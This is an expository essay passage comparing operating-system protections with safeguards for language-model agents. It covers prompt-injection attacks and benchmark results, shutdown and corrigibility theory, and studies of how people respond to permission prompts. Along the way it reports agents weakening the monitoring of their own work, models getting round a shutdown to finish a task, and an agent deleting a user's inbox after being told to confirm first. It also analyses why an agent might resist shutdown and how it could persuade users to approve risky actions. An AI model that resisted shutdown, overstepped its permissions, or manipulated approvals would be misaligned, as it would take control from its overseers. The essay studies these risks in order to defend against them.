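This protection is exact but narrow. It doesn't stop an attacker from misusing instructions that the program already contains, and it doesn't help with interpreters. The processor treats the text of a Python script as data, but the interpreter reads it and acts on it. Prompts are also data to the processor, so a model may still follow an instruction in a prompt even if the server keeps every prompt in non-executable memory.

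### A ranking learned from examples

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the ranking that most later work builds on. It introduces the ranking by comparing the model to an operating system in which "every instruction is executed as if it was in kernel mode", including instructions from strangers. It cites Multics and Unix as systems that solved this problem with levels of privilege.

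The comparison takes up one paragraph. It explains what is wrong and suggests that the remedy should be a hierarchy, but the remedy itself uses no mechanism from an operating system. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank the output of tools. (OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user.)

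For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed. Robustness to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system message without this training worked much less well. The researchers still considered their models "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

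The harness can reliably label each message with its source because ordinary code does the labeling. But the model's response to the label is learned, and the model is the component the ranking is supposed to restrain. By contrast, a program in ring 4 has no part in deciding whether ring 4 may write to a segment.

Even when it works, a rank also does less than a ring, because it sets which instruction the model should prefer but doesn't limit what the model can do. If a model wrongly obeys a web page, the resulting tool call has the same authority as one the user asked for.

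Later training work has borrowed more terms from computer security without changing this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term "no write up" for the constraint that tool output must not override a platform's safety rules. An operating system enforces such a rule by refusing the write, whereas here the rule affects how heavily training penalises a violation.

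### How often models keep the ranking

In early tests of six models, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that putting a rule in the system message did not reliably give it priority over the user's message, even when the two disagreed only about formatting. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models respond more to signs of authority and expertise than to formal markers of priority. An attacker could exploit this by writing in an official tone.

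By 2026 the best models had become much better at simple conflicts. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs of each. In some, the system prompt set a rule and the user asked for something that broke it. In the others, the user assigned a harmless task, such as summarising emails, and the text that a tool returned contained an instruction of its own. The scores give the percentage of cases in which the higher-ranked requirement survived:

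| Model | System rule against user | User's task against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| **Mean of all 32** | **84.6** | **69.6** |

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score covers 1,824 scenarios, or 9,120 runs. Even if the runs were independent and none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 3,000. The runs were not independent, because the scenarios came from a limited set of templates. More importantly, the injected instructions were written in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing an instruction until it works.

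The wording of a rule also mattered. Models followed a system rule 78% of the time on average when users directly asked them to break it, and 93% of the time when the system prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override the rule. A detailed warning about tool output raised Grok 4.20's score from 31% to 89%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5% with or without the warning.

When the system prompt forbade every tool call, models complied only 53% of the time, one of the weakest results. A harness can enforce that rule perfectly, without relying on the model, by refusing to carry out any tool call.

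Models do worse when they have to handle more levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels and no attackers. Each instruction carries a number, and the prompt includes the rule that the lower number takes priority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some two-level tests.

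A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with a lot of it. Each of those tasks has about six winning instructions, so a model that followed each one 92% of the time, independently, would pass about 61% of the tasks. A 92% success rate per instruction might be good enough for a writing assistant, but it would be very poor for a protection system.

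Zhang and colleagues also changed the notation so that the instruction with the higher number took priority. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about eight percentage points lower on the coding tasks as a result. When the researchers shifted the numbers slightly without changing their order, the result changed on 16% of GPT-5.4's tasks, though some of those would probably have changed on a rerun anyway. A processor comparing two ring numbers, by contrast, gives the same answer whenever their order is the same.

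Failures are also hard to notice. A program that breaks a ring rule triggers the supervisor, but a model that obeys the wrong instruction usually returns an ordinary-looking answer. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios and found that when a model followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

Using a second model to check the first may not help much. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. On a set of examples with frequent conflicts between system and user instructions, most judges did worse than random guessing and tended to prefer answers that followed the user. If developers used such a judge in training, it could reward the behaviour they were trying to remove.

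### Hardy's compiler

Programs that act for more than one party have caused trouble in operating systems too. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler collected statistics about how people used the language and wrote them to a file in the system directory. The operators therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

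Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

No check failed, because the compiler had the right to write to that file. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to show whose authority it meant to use. The company added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. The rules for opening a file became so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

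Capabilities solve the problem by combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file. The user supplies another for the debugging output, and cannot supply one for the billing file unless the user already has access to it. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe a version for modern Unix. A separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the file descriptor to the compiler, so the compiler never has to open a file from a name the user typed.

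The effective ring in Multics deals with a similar problem for memory addresses by having the processor track which rings could have influenced an address. Hardy's compiler received a file name as plain text, with no record of who had chosen it.

### A deputy that stays confusable

A model's prompt is also plain text from several parties. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this makes a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He was writing for security professionals who expect prompt injection to be mitigated the way SQL injection was.

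That problem is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the database the structure of the command separately from the values that users typed, so the database never interprets a value as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the model uses both the request and the hidden text to predict the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit the damage it can do.

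Nothing outside the model guarantees that it will keep instructions separate from data, whereas a database guarantees this for a parameterised query. This matters more than the fact that a model only predicts the next token, since a model also does arithmetic that way and can learn to do it very reliably.

Li and colleagues seem to disagree, calling prompt injection a confused deputy "in the original sense", the problem that capabilities were invented to solve. Capabilities do limit the harm, since a stranger's email cannot make an agent use access it lacks. But the programmer of Hardy's compiler decided in advance which capability served which purpose, and no user's input could swap them. If an agent has separate capabilities for reading and sending mail, the model decides how to use them after it has read the stranger's email. To solve the problem fully, ordinary code has to assign capabilities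 to steps before the model reads untrusted text, which is roughly what CaMeL does.

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. He also endorses a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This closely resembles the effective ring of Multics, but the Multics processor could apply the lower privilege to a single memory reference and then restore the original one. A stranger's text stays in the model's context, so the lower privilege has to stay too, which is the problem of spreading labels again.

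### The audit against Anderson's requirements

Li and colleagues' finding that prompt rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements comes from an audit of eleven kinds of defence. These are some of their verdicts:

| Defence | Cannot be bypassed | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text as data | No | No | No |
| Trained instruction hierarchy | Partly | No | No |
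| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reasons given for judging prompt rules inadequate are convincing. The model may not follow the rule. The rule is also in the same input as the text it is supposed to govern, so that text can contain arguments against it. Nobody can check in advance how a neural network will respond to the two together.

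The trained hierarchy is a harder case. Li and colleagues write that it fails all three requirements, but in their table they give it partial credit on the first. Training changes the model's weights, which an injected sentence cannot alter. The sentence can still get the model to act against its training, but that looks more like bypassing a check than tampering with one. The trained hierarchy is more than another rule in the prompt, though it still falls well short of a reference monitor.

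Li and colleagues grade defences outside the model somewhat generously on the last requirement. They ask whether people can check the *policy* in advance, but Anderson also required that the *mechanism* be checkable, and a sandbox that relies on an ordinary kernel does not meet that requirement.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on a model by comparing it to building memory protection on a "probabilistic NX bit". A monitor that correctly refuses access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for inputs that cause those failures.

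### What training still buys

A lower failure rate is still useful, especially when other barriers limit what a failure can do. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that training can lower that rate. They trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions that code could grade, while another model kept generating new attacks against it. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

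They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers could revise their attempts as they went along:

| Model | Tasks where the attack succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with a second model checking the output | 7.1% | 43 |

That is a large improvement against people who were trying hard, although the tasks were of the same types as those in the training. But when Guo and colleagues trained a model specifically to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate kept rising as it trained, though more slowly when the output check was in place. Users' preference scores for the improved model in ordinary conversation also fell slightly.

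David C lists this kind of training among the ways to make attacks harder, so the two positions are compatible. His warning is about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

### Instructions an agent should follow

A seemingly simpler rule would forbid models to follow any instruction in tool output, as the execute flag forbids running data. This works for some tasks. Nothing in a document should change what a translator does with it, so Wallace and colleagues treat every instruction inside the document as material to translate. But they also say that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful.

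Agents need some of those instructions. A tool's documentation explains how to use the tool, and a page such as issue 745 may refer to another that the agent ought to read. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the agent to a web browser, which routinely runs scripts from untrusted sites. The browser tracks which site each script came from and confines it to a sandbox. An agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and the researchers describe the instruction hierarchy as a sandbox that is "probabilistic at best".

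The ranking itself also requires interpretation. Guo and colleagues define it formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th source would accept, starting with the most trusted. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, the model follows each lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. This rule is less precise than the nested rings of Multics. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to read the latest email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to its sender. The assistant can do both, so the formula, taken literally, requires it to obey the email, unless the user's request also meant "and do nothing else that I didn't ask for". Wallace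 and colleagues avoid this by counting unrelated instructions as conflicts, but someone still has to judge what is unrelated.

In Multics, people made such judgements when they set the permissions on a segment, and the processor only compared numbers afterwards. An agent makes them while it works, and it can misjudge instructions from people it should obey. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. Ranking instructions by source cannot catch this kind of mistake, because the source may be legitimate and the agent may still misjudge how much the instruction permits.

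## Signals and shutdown

When an agent misjudges how much its instructions permit, somebody may have to stop it. An operating system can stop even a hostile program, and the term "kill switch" implies that AI can be stopped just as reliably.

### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

Unix-like systems have two main signals for ending a process. SIGTERM is in effect a request. It ends the process by default, but the programmer can have the process ignore it, or can supply a handler, code that runs when the signal arrives, so that the process can first finish writing a file or close its connections. A process cannot handle or ignore SIGKILL. The kernel never passes this signal to the program, but stops running the process, takes back its memory and closes its files.

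Administrators usually send SIGTERM first, wait a while, and send SIGKILL only if the process is still there. This gives a well-behaved program time to save its work and still stops a stuck or hostile one.

SIGKILL works because the kernel controls the processor. A hardware timer regularly interrupts whatever is running and returns control to the kernel, so a program cannot keep the processor by never pausing. But killing a process does not kill the child processes it has started, and it does not undo what the process has already done, such as sending an email or writing half of a file.

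According to Li and colleagues, a user can cancel an agent's run or kill its harness, but cannot send a stop request that the harness enforces after a grace period. Typing "please stop" only adds text to the model's input. An agent cancelled partway through an action may also repeat it after resuming, for instance by sending the same email twice. Li and colleagues want harnesses to support such a stop request and to have a watchdog outside the model that detects loops making no progress.

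### A stop that did not happen

Stopping a single task inside a running agent is unreliable too. Li and colleagues tried to stop a background task by its id in the three coding agents they studied, with five scripted runs each. Codex CLI stopped the right process every time by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

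This happened because the task id referred to a shell, not to the command itself. To run a command, a harness typically starts a shell, which then starts the command as a separate process. When the shell ended, the command became an orphan, and init, the process that adopts orphans on Unix, took it over. The task had also disappeared from the list, so the agent had no id left for a second attempt.

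This is an engineering fault that the model did not cause. Unix programmers know the problem from shell scripts whose child processes keep running after the scripts end. They have standard remedies, such as sending the signal to a whole group of processes. Li and colleagues found the fault because their checklist included a stable process id. They recommend using a task id that covers a process and all its descendants, and having the harness verify that a task has stopped. Verification matters more for an agent than for a person at a terminal, because the false report goes into the model's input and the model may then tell the user that the task has ended.

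### Before the signal arrives

Suppose engineers fix all of this, so that every stop ends every process. A signal still acts only when it arrives. *Human Control* (2023) breaks a shutdown into steps that show what this leaves out:

```
agent's first decision --> human's choice --> agent's second decision

|

v

outcome <---- shutdown
```

The formal model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which includes any sub-agents. Claude Code's fault lies between these two steps, because the harness accepted the stop but the process kept running. SIGKILL takes the second decision away from the agent but doesn't affect the first, which the agent makes before the human has chosen.

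An agent that expects a stop can use that first decision to make the stop less likely or less effective. It might start a process that keeps running after the agent stops, rush an irreversible step, or omit from its progress report a mistake that would have led the user to intervene. It could do this because a stop, like a refused request, would leave its task unfinished, even if it does not fear shutdown.

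Malware authors also plan for shutdown, and some have their programs run two processes that restart each other. Operating systems can handle this tactic, because a sandbox can limit which processes a program starts and can end them all together. But a sandbox can't detect what an agent has left out of a report. Whether an agent has any reason to resist shutdown in these ways depends on its goals, and researchers have studied that question with small mathematical models.

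### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a model in which a robot is considering an action. The robot's only aim is to benefit a human, but it is unsure whether the action would. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. A human who makes the wrong choice 30% of the time sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one, so deferring is worth

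$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 10 \;-\; 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 20 = 1.8$$

That is still the best of the robot's options. The result changes if the robot is 90% confident that the action is good:

| What the robot does | 60% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Defers to a human who errs 30% of the time | 1.8 | 5.7 |

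By its own estimate, the confident robot does better if it bypasses the fallible human. With these payoffs and this human, deferring is best only when the robot's confidence is between about 46% and 82%. At 90% confidence, deferring would be worthwhile only if the human's error rate were below about 18%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who never errs. If $U$ is the value of the action, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

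$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The robot's gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example, the gain is 6 at 60% confidence and 2 at 90%. It reaches zero when the robot is certain, and a robot that is certain will not defer if it expects the human to make any errors.

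A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human errs less when more is at stake. If that human blocked the +10 action 30% of the time, they would allow the −20 action only about 16% of the time under the same formula. Deferring at 90% confidence would then be worth 6.0, still less than 7. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

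Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But bypassing the human is a problem when the robot's 90% confidence is mistaken, because the human's objection was supposed to catch such mistakes. Designers could make the robot less confident, but a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants is less useful. In the simulations, this loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

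A process cannot disable SIGKILL, but an agent that can send a payment in a second can still finish before the human has had a chance to look, however reliable its off switch is. In the game, this is a form of "acting without asking", which covers every way of avoiding oversight.

The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection to this from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It would welcome information about colours but might still resist anyone who objected to paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With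 other sources, a robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### What interruptions teach

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, an agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning explicitly about the human. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, a box outside is worth 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors, even though the human only wanted to keep it dry. In another setting, the same kind of learning could lead a robot to disable its stop button.

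Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with one that determines its actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether interruptions prevent this depends on the agent's learning rule.

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good each action $a$ is in each state $s$. After taking an action, receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

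$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Because of the maximum, Q-learning values the robot's step outside by the *best* action available there, which is carrying a box. Even if the human then stops the robot, that value doesn't change. Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible.

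*Sarsa*, another standard method, updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the maximum value available. If the human stops the robot outside, the low value of stopping lowers the estimated value of stepping outside, and after enough rainy-day interruptions the robot learns to stay in. A small change to the update rule fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, when an interruption occurs. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this makes Sarsa safely interruptible as well.

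The proofs require the button to fail sometimes, because if people always interrupted the robot in some state, it could never explore what lies beyond. The failure rate must shrink towards zero over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press at the millionth step takes effect about 93% of the time, which no administrator would accept from SIGKILL. Presses at two successive steps would both fail only about 0.5% of the time, and other settings make the button more reliable but slow exploration.

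The result also has limited relevance to LLM agents. Developers commonly train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can have the same property. A deadline or an administrator's email in its context can also lead a language model to predict a stop, even if it has never been stopped before. Finally, the theory assumes that the reward is correct and that only the interruptions distort it.

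Orseau and Armstrong set aside interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as one at two o'clock every night. In these cases, people want the agent to anticipate the stop and leave its work in good order, as a program does when it handles SIGTERM, but not to resist being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need "a completely different solution".

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list what people would want from an agent in this position. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it must:

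- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The first requirement is partly that the agent tolerate being turned off, and SIGKILL makes that tolerance unnecessary. The other requirements concern how the agent behaves while it is running.

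Soares and colleagues then tried to get good shutdown behaviour out of an agent's goals. Their agent maximises one payoff if nobody presses its button and another, for shutting down, if somebody does. The difficulty is setting the second payoff. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 and there is an even chance that somebody presses the button. By taking a step that lowers the value of its task to 9, the agent can change that chance to 10% or to 90%. Its expected payoffs are then:

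| Payoff for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | **27.9** |

If an agent expects less reward from shutting down than from continuing to run, it interferes to stay on. If it expects more, it tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming enough to make people press the shutdown button. The agent leaves the button alone only when the two rewards are roughly equal.

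Matching the two values makes the agent indifferent to the button, but not corrigible. If the button broke, an indifferent agent would have no reason to repair it. With the numbers above, leaving it broken would be worth 10, while repairing it would be worth 9.5 because the repair would set the task back by the same amount. The values could also stop matching. If the task turned out to be worth 15 while shutting down was still worth 10, the agent would again have a reason to prevent a press. Armstrong has proposed a technique for keeping an agent indifferent, but Soares and colleagues conclude that no proposal they know of meets all their requirements.

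Soares and colleagues reject the obvious alternative of penalising the agent for deception and for interfering with the shutdown button. They argue that the agent would still benefit from influencing its programmers and would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition did not cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They also think it is generally unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

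That is a fair description of what an operating system tries to do with malware, since its guarantees have to hold for any program. Soares and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable agent would find a gap in the restraint, and the sandbox escapes in 2026 give that worry some support. However, engineers can test whether a signal ends a process, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent lacks the incentive to avoid the signal. Developers can work on both reliable shutdown signals and agents with no incentive to avoid them, but until such a test exists, it would be rash to rely on the agent's incentives alone.

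### The shutdown problem and its critics

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a later version of the problem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The puzzle is that the third condition seems to undermine the second.

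Thornley's agent can leave the button alone or act to make a press more or less likely. He assumes that its preferences are orderly in several standard ways, for example that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and that it plans by predicting what it will do later and working backwards. More contentiously, he assumes that it does not care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results. From these assumptions he proves that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent a press, and that one with the opposite preference will reliably cause a press. Only an agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone.

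Thorstad replies that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Also, an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it, so Thornley's contentious assumption fails. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train that specific dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

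This reply is strongest for the case Thorstad has in mind, an urgent request to prevent an existential catastrophe. Most stops are more mundane. If a user cancels a run because it has become too expensive, the agent learns little from the request about whether its work is harmful. Thorstad's definition of the problem also requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, but his model begins with the request and so leaves out anything the agent does beforehand to prevent it. An agent that cares enough about people's wishes would not try to prevent requests either, but its compliance then depends entirely on how well training has instilled that care.

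Such care might also fail to carry over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar apply the counting argument about shutdown to this case, assuming that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits the situations the agent has already encountered. Thorstad objects that agents generalise from training. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, but he accepts that more practice with shutdown requests during training would help.

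Thornley's own proposal is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would have no reason to prolong a run or cut it short. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise argues for gaps in an agent's preferences, combined with uncertainty like that in the off-switch game. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested Thornley's proposal by training simple agents on small grids, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and to choose the length almost at random.

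Thorstad objects that an agent indifferent to the length of its run can achieve less. If a short run collects one coin and a long run collects a hundred, an agent that picks between them at random averages 50.5, while one that prefers the long run gets all hundred. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. In practice, an indifferent LLM agent would have no reason to ask for the extra hour it needed to finish a job.

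It is unclear whether current models need such measures. In recent tests, some leading models circumvented a shutdown to finish a task, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the behaviour. Researchers therefore dispute whether it shows a motive to stay on or only a conflict between two instructions. Developers can resolve a conflict by stating which instruction takes priority, but an agent with a motive to stay on could read that statement as a warning of what to prevent.

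## Permission prompts when the requester can argue

When something stops an agent, it is usually the harness, which pauses before an action to ask the user for permission. Operating systems do the same with permission dialogs. When a phone app requests the camera, the operating system asks the owner and gives the app access only if they agree.

A permission prompt protects the owner only if the operating system writes the question, because an app could describe copying the contact list as a routine update. The app must also be unable to adapt the question to the person answering it. Engineers can largely ensure both conditions. But the owner also has to notice the question and understand what a yes would permit. Owners often failed to do this long before anyone used agents.

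### What Android users noticed

In 2012, Android displayed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. The developer chose the permissions from a list of 134. Android supplied a description of each, sometimes with a warning about how a malicious app could misuse it. The owner could accept all the permissions or cancel the installation.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study in which 25 others installed apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

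About a quarter of the laboratory participants did understand permissions reasonably well, and a fifth could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect other users by writing reviews. Reviews work for an app that thousands of people install, but an agent's request typically concerns one command in one person's files, so nobody else has reviewed it.

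### What changes when an agent asks

Suppose an agent asks permission to run a script that deletes files. It can describe this as "cleaning up temporary files" and say that the task cannot continue otherwise. It can make the request just after the user has approved ten similar ones. If the user refuses, it can propose a different command with the same effect. A model trained to finish tasks and explain itself helpfully might do all of this without intending to deceive, and its explanation might be true.

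Ordinary apps can do some of this too. iPhone developers write a one-sentence explanation for the dialog, and apps can often choose when to ask. But the developer writes that sentence before the app has any users, and recent versions of Android stop showing a request after the user has refused it twice. An agent writes its explanation with the user's whole conversation as input, and a harness cannot easily detect when the agent rewords a request the user has already refused.

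Sometimes the agent controls whether the user is asked for permission. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A permission prompt is a control only if the harness displays it regardless of what the model outputs.

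Even when the harness displays a prompt, people can approve it for bad reasons. They may stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. Any program that asks too often can cause this habituation. An agent can also persuade users, who then read the request and approve it because of the agent's reasons. Asking less often may reduce habituation, but it doesn't make those reasons more reliable.

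### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone do not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

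A test with requests that people ought to refuse is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

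Habituation would produce this decline, but the decline accounts for only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some had probably formed the habit of approving prompts before the study. Testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so people might do better with their own company's database. Anthropic had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, since it published the result to explain why it was making automated approval the default.

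Evidence from code review points in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, though the typical change was no smaller. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects. The paper attributes the rise in approval of agents' changes and the drop in comments to habituation. Reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was usually good, and approval rates cannot rule that out.

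Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily take the same care when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so warning people about the risks may not help much alone.

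Many users bypass permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

### What persuasion experiments do and do not show

There is good evidence that models can change people's minds in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A conversation moved people's agreement with a political statement by about nine points out of 100 on average, compared with a control group. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%. Where these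 methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

That last finding is the most relevant to permission prompts. If developers rewarded an agent for getting its requests approved, training might favour persuasive explanations over true ones.

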